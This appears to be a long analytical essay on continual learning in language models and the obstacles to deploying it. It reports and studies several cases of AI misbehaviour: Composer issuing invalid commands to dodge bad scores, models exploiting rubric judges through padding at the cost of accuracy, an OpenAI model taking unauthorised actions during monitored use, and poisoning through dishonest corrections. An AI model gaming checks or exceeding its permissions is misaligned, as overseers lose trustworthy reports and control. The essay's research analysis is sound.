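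Besides Tab, their main commercial example is Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which in 2021 began updating its system for matching drivers with riders based on the results of its own matches. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and Lyft earned over $30 million more in annual revenue. The example shows that a large company can trust a system that keeps learning, after extensive tests in which it alternated between the old and new systems. But Lyft's system is not a language model, and it learns from a very clear signal, which is whether a ride happens. The example therefore provides little evidence about forgetting in a model with thousands of different skills.

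Companies already retrain their models periodically, which Behdin and colleagues accept as a form of continual learning, but they would prefer the system to decide when and how to update. Even Cursor doesn't meet that standard, because its engineers' tests determine whether each version is released. For now, those tests seem to be a strength, given what Composer did with its reward.

Their argument also depends on having a signal to learn from, as they acknowledge. Many office jobs fall between having a signal and having none, because Cursor's method would count a client's silence as approval.

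### What small models gained and forgot

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested a way for models to learn without any score. They had small models play two simple games without being told the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3×3 grid without falling into either of two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target on a 6×6 grid. After each move, the model gets a description of what happened, for example that the player hit a wall.

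The model plays a batch of games and writes general lessons from them. The training procedure then uses self-distillation, with the lessons as feedback that only the teacher can read. The improved model plays again, writes better lessons, and goes through another round of training. The company that trains the model needs only the records of play, not access to the game. This would suit real deployment, though the customer would have to share the records.

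The table gives the percentage of new game maps that the models solved.

| Model and game | Source of experience | Experience in context | After updating the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban (7.5% without experience) | Raw records of play | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Written lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake (7.3% without experience) | Lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B | 18.0% | 22.7% |
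| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Its own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Training on raw records produced almost no improvement, so an agent that can write good notes may also be easier to train. The updated models outperformed models that had the lessons in their context. Further rounds raised scores again, and by the third round the 1.7B model's replies in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter.

The small model learned more from its own lessons than from the larger model's. In the banking experiment, by contrast, Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own. One possible reason is that many of the banking notes recorded the correct action, which any model can copy, while a strategy for a game may require planning that a small model can't do. Dong and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

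To measure forgetting, they tested the 1.7B model on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Its score stayed close to its starting value after two rounds of self-distillation. When they trained it on the teacher's answers instead of its own, it learned less about the game and its IF-Eval score clearly fell. Earlier studies had also found that models forget less when they train on their own attempts. If this holds for larger models, developers should be careful about training directly on text that users have rewritten, and should probably use the rewrite as a hint for self-distillation.

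But this setting is much easier than real work because the games give immediate, always correct feedback on every move. Even so, each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 games. IF-Eval covers only one kind of skill that the model might have lost.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", needed much less experience. The system stores an agent's recent conversations and trains an adapter on them while the agent keeps working, then loads the updated adapter without restarting the model. The test used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and 100 scenarios in which the agent had to follow its operator's rules while another model, acting as the user, tried to make it break them. This attacker adapted as the agent improved. Before any learning, it reduced the agent's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%.

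The agent received the scenarios in five groups of 20 and could attempt each scenario only once. A verifier scored every attempt. Fallah and colleagues compared several ways of learning from the results, including two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE++. They ran each method nine times.

| Method | Final success, all groups | Success on groups not yet met | Forgetting, in points |
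|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – | – |
| Earlier examples in context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 |

Updating the weights with self-distillation produced three times the final success rate of putting examples in the context, with about half the forgetting. Forgetting is measured as how far the agent's success on an earlier group had fallen from its best level by the end. This is strong evidence for weight updates in this setting, but the gap might be smaller for larger models, which use their context better than an 8B model does.

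A hundred scenarios is a realistic amount of feedback, since a video editor who received ten corrections a week would collect that many in ten weeks. The system gets more out of each scenario by training on it repeatedly, which is one of the ways Greenblatt expected developers to make up for poor sample efficiency. With REINFORCE++, using each conversation for more updates improved results up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50, which self-distillation could handle.

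Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier groups of the same task, so their measure would not show whether an agent that learned to resist manipulation had also become worse at arithmetic or too stubborn with honest users. Scoring whether a video clip suits a host's taste is also much harder than scoring whether a reply broke a rule.

### Google's designs with several speeds of memory

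While Cursor and the two research groups change how developers train an ordinary model, researchers at Google have been trying to change the model itself. They describe today's models as having memory at only two speeds, a context that changes with every token and weights that stay fixed. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) proposed treating a model as a set of smaller learning problems, one inside another, to reduce or avoid catastrophic forgetting.

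Their design, Hope, has a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. Each block collects errors over a fixed number of tokens and then changes its weights once. If the blocks updated every thousand, every hundred thousand and every ten million tokens, an agent that wrote 30 million tokens in a week would update the fast block 30,000 times, the middle one 300 times and the slow one three times. The fast block could hold the details of the current task while the slow one gradually learned what kept recurring. *Hope Architecture* (2026), a set of notes on the design, reports that Hope did better than standard models on tests of continual learning, but at sizes of 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, which are tiny by current standards.

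Updating weights at different speeds only postpones forgetting, because the model's total capacity stays the same and new information eventually overwrites old. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds periods in which the model takes in little or no new information and reorganises what it has. Google publicised this work in October.

In the first stage of sleep, consolidation, the system switches on unused weights in a slower block. The model from before this change then serves as teacher to the enlarged one, so that recent knowledge moves into the new weights without overwriting the old ones. The system can then clear the fast block for reuse.

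The next stage is "dreaming", in which the model trains on data it generated. Many language models contain *experts*, smaller networks, only a few of which process each token. During dreaming, the system picks experts at random, including ones that would not normally work together, so that the model generates examples that mix different areas of knowledge. The model then trains on the more useful examples.

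According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, Google reported that when the model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier languages hardly fell. Ordinary training and in-context learning both led to forgetting. The method also absorbed facts from documents better than ordinary training did. Google used open Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights. It did not report how much computing a period of sleep needs, and nobody outside the team has yet replicated the results.

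The translation result is the most direct evidence in this group that a model can keep adding skills without losing earlier ones. But the model learned from documents rather than users' reactions, and Google has not said it will use the method in a product. Consolidation also loses detail by design, so exact rules would still need to be kept in notes. Mistakes in the weights would be harder to fix than mistakes in notes, which anyone can delete, because researchers don't yet have a reliable way to remove a single fact from a model's weights.

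The name can cause confusion because *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, May 2026) describes a different method. Its model periodically turns recent context into quickly changing weights before the system clears the KV cache. This method is closer to a replacement for compaction than a way to learn from feedback.

### A model that edited its own weights

In November 2026 the preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* attracted attention as a step towards self-improving AI. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B a workspace for writing code, a set of graded answers to mathematics problems, and access to its own weights. They blocked all normal training methods. The model could run itself up to 20 times in a session to test an edit, and then had to submit or withdraw it.

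The model's best edit to its own weights raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edits in five of the eight sessions, and smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Fan and colleagues say the model's accuracy only rises over the eight sessions, but The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that each session started from the original weights, so a better edit replaced an earlier one instead of adding to its gains. By contrast, *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), another preprint from the same month, lets the edited model write the next edit.

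The original model sometimes repeated a sentence until it ran out of tokens, in one case 549 times. Part of the gain came from the edited model doing this less, which is useful but different from learning new mathematics. The experiment used graded problems, not feedback from users, so it doesn't bring forward the date at which agents learn from deployment. It does suggest that a model might one day diagnose and repair a specific weakness with much less computing than retraining needs. Each session behind the largest gains took a few hours on one chip.

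### Why each user does not get a separate model

Even a perfect learning method would not solve the cost problem that Nesov described, because providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. If 64 people share a model the size of Llama 3 70B, the chips can read its 140 GB of weights from memory once and produce the next token for all 64. The chips would have to hold and read nearly 9,000 GB to produce the same 64 tokens if each person had a full copy.

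An adapter avoids most of this cost. Suppose one of the model's layers multiplies its input x by a table of weights W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction made from two thin tables, A and B:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, they contain about 262,000 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole model takes about 0.55 GB. The provider can still read W once for everyone and apply each person's correction separately. The shared model plus one adapter for each of 64 users would take about 175 GB, a quarter more than the model alone.

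Without compression, the KV cache of such a model needs 0.55 GB for about 1,700 tokens, so an adapter that replaced several pages of instructions would save memory. Fallah and colleagues note from earlier research that adapters may also reduce forgetting. If a provider finds a problem, it can remove the adapter and return to the original model.

Training and testing are harder to share. Fallah and colleagues used one high-end chip to run their 8B model and another to train it. A provider could train many users' adapters in turn on the same chip, but it would also have to check each one. Cursor tests a single new version every few hours. A provider with a million personal adapters would have a million versions to test. Each might have lost a different skill, and often only one user would be there to notice. An adapter for a whole firm is a more realistic starting point, because a firm produces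 more feedback than a single user does and can afford its own tests.

A new base model also makes every adapter obsolete, which is one reason Mowshowitz prefers notes. The Microsoft method partly solves this, since the lessons exist as text before they go into the weights, and a firm could keep the text and train a new adapter from it whenever it changed models. The Frozen Lake results suggest this would preserve only part of the benefit, because the small model learned less from another model's lessons than from its own. The new model would probably have to do the job for a while and write some lessons of its own.

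## Whether skill spreads from checkable tasks to the rest of work

To train a model from use, developers need some signal of how well it did, and most office work has no equivalent of a software test. Developers can train on mathematics and code and rely on the skill carrying over, have another model score the work against written criteria, or use experts' judgements and real results as the reward. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the first two approaches produced gains, but skill carried over unevenly to work unlike the training tasks, and models learned to exploit the written criteria.

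### Why a reliable check matters so much

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training procedure compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This takes many graded attempts. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a coding model on 1,700 tasks. Training ran for 108 rounds, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per round, and a program graded all 13,824 attempts. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each would have needed 3,456 hours, or nearly 21 months of full-time work.

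A language model can grade that many attempts too, but its errors are more dangerous than their average size suggests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores does limited harm, because over thousands of attempts it helps good and bad work about equally. Bias does more harm because it pushes scores the same way every time. If a judge adds 0.1 for length, the long memos in a group of eight equally good ones will always get a positive advantage, so the model will learn to write long memos even though they are no better. Judges also tend to give higher scores to flattery and to answers that vouch for their own correctness.

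Tests also have loopholes. Cursor found that Composer issued invalid commands to avoid bad scores. An engineer can close that kind of loophole with a new rule, but removing a judge's bias toward confident prose is much harder.

A pass-or-fail check can also give a model too little to learn from. If the model has a 5% chance of success, all attempts in a group of eight will fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the model will learn nothing from that group. Mehta and colleagues therefore rewarded each attempt for the fraction of requested checks it passed, but gave zero to any attempt that broke something that had worked before. Training on work without tests needs a similar way to tell a poor attempt from a slightly better one.

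### From mathematics and code to other subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found very little transfer from mathematics and code to less structured subjects. The researchers compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 points on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

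Those models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems. It gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on other tasks. The gap widened with further training before levelling off. A Llama model given the same kind of training did improve on other tasks, but only by 1.4 points, compared with 6.5 on mathematics. Larger models were no better at carrying gains over to other tasks, though the largest in the study had only 32 billion weights.

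Training in one office subject didn't reliably help with another. When a model was trained on financial questions, its score on a test of checking statements against tables fell from 64% to 48%.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found much more transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, where they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%, and on a coding test from 29.7% to 40.6%. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. When they trained the same model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions, that average fell to 21.1%. This fits the earlier evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own attempts.

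The starting models probably explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues mostly chose models that could already follow instructions. Huan and colleagues started with a model that had only been pretrained and often couldn't give usable answers. Its score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after mathematics training, but training it to copy worked solutions raised the score just as much. Much of that gain may have come from learning to give usable answers, which deployed agents can already do.

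Both studies also used tests with known answers, even for subjects such as law. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also tested open-ended conversation, which is closer to uncheckable work. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions each and varied the questions and the reward separately. One reward was based on whether the final answer was correct, and the other came from a *preference model*, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and scores a whole reply without a correct answer to compare it with.

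| Training questions and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects, preference model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Conversation, preference model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

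The conversation score is the share of comparisons in which a judge model chose the trained model's reply over a standard one, adjusted for the length of the replies.

Training on mathematics clearly improved conversation, but training on conversation improved it about twice as much and helped with mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap in conversation. A model that other researchers trained with an answer check on 46 times as many questions scored only 30.3% on conversation. The preference model made a large difference only when the questions allowed replies to differ in more than the final answer.

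These results suggest that some skill spreads from checkable work, but that the gains level off well below what direct training can achieve. The model was small, though, and the "conversation" task mostly required writing a single good reply. The scores also came from a judge model, which may share some biases with the preference model that provided the reward.

### Working habits that carry over

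For agents, the habits of finishing a job may matter more than knowledge of a subject. After Mehta and colleagues trained the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code, it improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On SWE-Marathon, which requires building complete software systems that experts estimate would take a person up to 400 hours, it completed five of the 20 tasks, up from one. None of its training tasks was anywhere near that long. On another benchmark, with a harness it had never trained in, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%.

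Before training, many of the model's failures were near misses. On one benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case, the model built nearly everything in a 20-item specification but put two functions in the wrong place, so 16 of the 137 tests failed. After training, it put them in the right place and passed all 137. In another task, it had to write a program to decompress files but had no sample files to try it on, so it first wrote a compressor to make some.

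Checking each requirement and finding independent evidence would also help with a business memo. But Mehta and colleagues tested only coding tasks, and they looked for these habits mainly in tasks the model had newly solved, which will tend to show the best results of training.

Even within coding, transfer depends on how similar the tasks are. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that training a model to write short scripts did not carry over well to fixing problems in whole code repositories. Although writing documentation for a repository is a simple task, training on it helped more, presumably because the model had to navigate the same kind of project.

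*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested a bigger jump, from office work to software. The team trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks that involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsers, but no software engineering. A program graded the files the agent produced. The model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on a test of command-line work.

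After training, the share of the agent's software attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The agent also became more careful with office data. When a task required a shop's conversion rate, the untrained model divided clicks by store views, which gave rates above 100%. The trained model worked out the order of events and divided store views by clicks.

This is good evidence that habits can cross from one field to another, but it comes from a single training run. The model had also first learned from 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and the experiment can't separate the effect of copying those attempts from the effect of reinforcement learning. The skill moved from office tasks to software tasks, and a program could check both, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when no check exists. The researchers in both studies work for Surge AI, which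 sells training tasks like these.

### Scoring a memo against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one particular piece of work, with a weight for each. Another model, acting as judge, decides which criteria the work meets. In the simplest version, described by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Rubrics as Rewards*,

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

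Checking a final answer against the correct one amounts to using a rubric with one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a serious fault 0.9.

Suppose an agent writes a memo advising the owner of a small firm on whether to outsource payroll. The first version is short. It recommends outsourcing, compares the costs accurately, and warns that wages could be late in the first month. The second version adds a promise to "monitor this risk closely", a timetable of "planning, transition and review", and a remark that staff may have questions.

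| Criterion | Weight | Short memo | Padded memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the cost of both options | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Names the main risk and how to reduce it | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Gives a timetable | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the effect on staff | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids unsupported figures | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 4.6 in total | 2.9 ÷ 4.6 = 0.63 | 4.6 ÷ 4.6 = 1.00 |

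The owner learns nothing useful from the additions, but the score rises from 0.63 to 1.00. Training would therefore make padding more likely.

A better judge would solve only part of the problem. It would not count watching a risk as reducing it, which would lower the padded memo's score to 0.85. But the memo does contain a timetable and mention the staff, so a judge that applies the rubric correctly must credit both. Even if the padded memo also contained an invented savings figure and the judge caught it, the memo would score 0.65, still slightly above the honest memo's 0.63.

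The firm could add criteria against filler and vague timetables, but the model would then learn to exploit whatever the new list left out. It is far easier to list what a good memo should contain than to list every way a memo can be bad.

### What models gain from rubrics, and how they exploit them

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on questions in medicine and science. In their best version, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall rating instead of adding up the weights of the criteria met. The table shows results on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

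| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, with no other guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly worked better than asking a judge how good an answer was, but showing the judge a reference answer would have produced about two-thirds of the gain. So to train an agent to write payroll memos, someone may first have to write, or at least find, many good examples.

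GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, judged the answers in both training and the main evaluation. That matters because a later study by some of the same researchers, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4o-mini as an example of a weak judge. They trained a similar model on medical and science questions and had three of the strongest models available check the judge's decisions.

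At each stage of training, the three stronger models checked the criteria the judge had just begun to mark as met. Early in the medical training, they unanimously rejected 39% of these, a share that later rose to 65%. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. Often the judge had accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or had credited it with something it didn't contain. On HealthBench, the model improved until step 200 of training and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, while the judge's scores kept rising.

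With a much stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and the HealthBench score kept improving, but the medical model still learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of answer quality. The three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

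The rubric weights probably explain much of this. About 90% of the total weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. The payroll rubric gives about 20% of its weight to avoiding a fault, but padding an answer still raises its score.

The final comparison relies on models' judgments, so it doesn't prove that doctors would prefer the untrained answers. But the three checking models agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with one another. A capable model can now apply a criterion roughly as an expert would, but it is harder to write down all the criteria that matter.

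One partial remedy is to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does, so that the model can't keep tailoring its answers to the same list. Removing 30–50% worked best. It made the reward harder to exploit and barely lowered scores on the full rubrics. However, the method can't penalise a fault that the full rubric doesn't list.

Developers can also combine rubrics with reliable checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which using checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. But mixing rewards can involve a trade-off. Yin and colleagues trained on half mathematics and half conversation. When they used an answer check for the mathematics instead of the preference model, the MATH500 score rose from 78.6% to 81.0%, but the conversation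 score fell from 54.0% to 46.5%.

Training with rubrics has had some success on simulated office jobs. For *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer-support organisation with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools, and had experts write the criteria. One pass of training raised a model's success rate on new tasks there from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model's scores also rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use. This is another study by Surge AI, but the gains on outside tests make it less likely that the model had only learned the simulator's quirks.

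A task counted as a success only if the agent met every criterion. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were leading models in early 2026, each solved fewer than 35% of the tasks. Full completion is what matters to a customer who needs both a refund and a corrected address, and it can be much lower than partial credit. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements would earn 90% partial credit on average, but would meet all ten only about 35% of the time.

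### Experts and real outcomes as the reward

Experts can judge work without writing down every criterion. An experienced manager can reject the padded memo without a rule against timetables. But expert time is expensive, so developers usually collect a limited number of judgements and train a preference model to imitate them. Yin and colleagues found that this can work well for conversation, and that even smaller preference models, with 3 or 4 billion weights, produced far better conversation than any answer check did.

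A preference model learns from people's choices, so it is limited by how well they can judge what they are comparing. Most people can say which of two chat replies they like better, but far fewer can tell which of two payroll memos gives sounder advice, particularly if the worse one is better written. A model trained on their choices will learn to give higher scores to better writing.

Real outcomes would show whether the advice was good. Cursor already uses programmers' reactions as this kind of feedback, but they arrive within minutes and in huge numbers. The result of a payroll decision might take a year to appear, and it would depend on the supplier and the economy as well as the memo's advice.

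Suppose good memos led to a good outcome 60% of the time and mediocre ones 50% of the time. A developer would need to follow nearly 400 memos of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That result would show only which kind of memo is better, and the model would still have to learn which sentences made it better. Nobody can rerun the year with a different memo to find out, and Patel makes the same point about elections and court cases.

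Outcomes may work as a source of reward in areas such as advertising or customer support, where a firm handles thousands of similar cases and sees the results quickly. They work poorly for rare decisions, which are often the ones firms pay experts most to make.

### Amodei's claim and the case against it

Patel suggested that Amodei's emphasis on verification showed a lack of confidence that models would generalize from checkable work to other work. Amodei answered that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" of this kind. Patel said that people get good at both kinds of work, so a model that really generalized should too. Amodei replied that generalization was why he was almost sure of success.

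They also disagreed about where checkable work ends. Patel said that even a software engineer may have to write long memos about a grand vision. Amodei thought this was more the company's job than the engineer's, though he accepted that engineers write design documents. If he is right, developers could automate most software engineering without much transfer to other kinds of work, and progress in coding would be weak evidence about the fourth step.

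Others judge that developers have worked hard to broaden reinforcement learning and that the gains have not been large. Their main evidence is that the finished models are uneven. A model may solve an open mathematics problem yet show worse judgement than an intern on ordinary software work. Its performance drops noticeably on tasks unlike those it was trained on. METR's November results, in which models did worse on tasks that needed judgement, are consistent with this.

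Scores on less checkable work have still gone up. On HealthBench Professional, a harder medical benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60%, clearly better than GPT-5. But the improvement could have come from skill spreading from mathematics and code or from the developer training directly on medical questions. In his December 2025 essay, Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks much of the progress on benchmarks comes from billions of dollars spent on experts, including doctors, to write questions and example answers for the abilities being tested. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid specialists to turn their reasoning into rules.

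Neither side has published the data that would settle the question. Amodei presumably has internal results but cited none. His critics can see the finished models but not what went into training them. The controlled studies support a weaker version of Amodei's claim, that training on checkable work improves some other work, but less than training on that work directly. But these studies used much smaller models than Anthropic's and mostly trained them on a single kind of task, whereas Amodei expects generalization to come from a variety of tasks.

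A developer could test his claim by leaving one profession out of reinforcement learning. For example, it could train a model on everything except legal drafting, then have lawyers compare contracts the model wrote before and after that training, without knowing which were which.

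## What could delay release once the methods work

A company with a working method for learning from use still has to decide whether to sell it. The wait could be long. One of the safety researchers surveyed in 2026 thought working prototypes were considerably more likely within three years than widespread use. A model that keeps changing needs repeated testing, and users can teach it bad lessons. It might also reveal one customer's information to another, and what it has learned may be useless once a better model comes out.

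### Testing a model that keeps changing

A company that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor has done, would produce about 1,750 versions a year. Suppose each version were 0.1% worse than the last at some task, far too little for a test to detect. If the company compared each version only with its predecessor, the model could lose half its ability at that task in 693 updates, or less than five months, without failing a test. Comparing every version with one fixed, fully tested model would catch the decline, but only in abilities the company tested.

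Faults may also be hard to trace. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that models with several learning systems running at once can become very hard to control, because nobody knows which system made a mistake. This could be a problem for designs like Google's, in which different blocks learn at different speeds.

OpenAI has already had to withdraw a model because of behaviour its tests missed, even though the model was not learning from users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. While some staff were using it under monitoring, the model took unauthorised actions that the existing tests did not cover. It often kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier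 models tended to stop.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that follows a whole job, not just single actions, and can pause the job. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access and several weeks later had seen no serious failure of the safeguards.

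OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long jobs. One of the repairs was to train the model to remember them, which kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. Better working memory might therefore bring release forward as well as make agents more useful. However, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and this must be at least as true of a model whose weights change during use.

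Present safety rules fit frequent small updates poorly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets requirements according to what a model can do. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework then required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. But an update that made a bookkeeping agent accept emailed bank details without enough checking could ruin a client without bringing the agent near a Critical capability. A bad entry in the agent's notes could cause the same harm without any training.

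Dario Amodei has proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before each new round of training and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If every small update counted as training, a model updated every five hours would need about 1,750 assessments a year. A workable law would have to define how much a model can change before it needs a new assessment, and would have to cover saved notes too.

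A law requiring risk reports and tests might not delay releases much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements for them that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He also worries that mandatory tests would have no real force.

### Lessons that are wrong on purpose

An agent that learns from corrections will also learn from mistaken or dishonest ones. In the survey of safety researchers, everyone who answered the question expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities. One respondent thought AI companies had held back continual learning because they can't know what users will write, and so can't control how the model behaves as it learns.

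A false lesson in shared weights could affect every customer, while a false note in one firm's files affects only that firm. Having many honest users gives less protection on rare topics. A thousand dishonest ratings would hardly change the average of ten million, but they would outnumber the honest ones on a topic that only 500 people had asked about.

*Experience Rot* measured how much damage wrong lessons can do even when nobody plants them maliciously. Agents failed more often as the number of outdated examples they had seen increased, and after ten they succeeded only about a quarter of the time. A patient attacker would presumably try to supply several examples that agree with each other.

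Learning can also protect an agent. In the CLaaS experiment, updating the weights made an agent much better at resisting a manipulative user. But the researchers' own verifier scored every attempt, and if the attacker had controlled the scores, the same training would have taught the agent to give in.

Companies can check who sent a correction, limit how much one account can change, and hold new lessons back until they have tested them. All of these slow the agent's learning. A correction made on Monday might not take effect by Friday if it has to wait for a weekly review, and a small firm may have nobody to do the review.

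### Private information in shared weights

Training on a customer's corrections can teach the model the customer's private details. If a customer rewrites a paragraph about an unpaid invoice and the developer trains the model to predict the new text, the model also becomes more likely to produce the customer's name and the invoice amount. Another user with a similar request might then see them. Training on ratings is probably less risky than training on rewritten text, but it can still expose private details because it also uses the conversation that the user rated.

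Filters for private data would help but would have to be extremely good. If one in a hundred of the 400 million daily requests to Cursor's Tab model contained something private and a filter caught 99.9% of those, about 4,000 would still get through every day. The model would not necessarily repeat the private details, but a company would find it hard to prove to a bank or hospital that the model never would.

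Keeping private facts out of the weights is safer. *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, suggests leaving facts in the context window or external memory, saving tested procedures as skills, and putting only stable behaviour that recurs often into trainable weights. A bookkeeping agent could then learn to ask before moving income between quarters, while the client's name stayed in a file the firm controls.

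Separate adapters for each firm would also stop leaks between customers, but not leaks within a firm, such as from payroll staff to other employees. Firms would also no longer benefit from one another's feedback. This matters most for small firms, which produce too little feedback to train an agent well on their own.

### A new model every few months

Mowshowitz and Hammond object to personal updates because better models keep arriving. In Mowshowitz's view, a customer must either start again every few months or stay one model behind.

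Recent releases support this argument. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later, on 17 November. A customer making ten corrections a week would need about that long to supply as many examples as CLaaS learned from, so the old model might have learned enough to be useful just as the new one came out.

The underlying models may also be changing more than they used to. OpenAI has published figures on how well its pretrained models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that these figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

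The reply to Mowshowitz and Hammond is that if a firm has saved the jobs and the corrections, the new model can attempt the same jobs and train on the same corrections. This works well for choosing clips from a transcript, because the old transcripts are still available. It is harder for a job that depended on other people's replies. The new agent might ask a client a different question from the one the old agent asked, and nobody has a record of how the client would have answered it.

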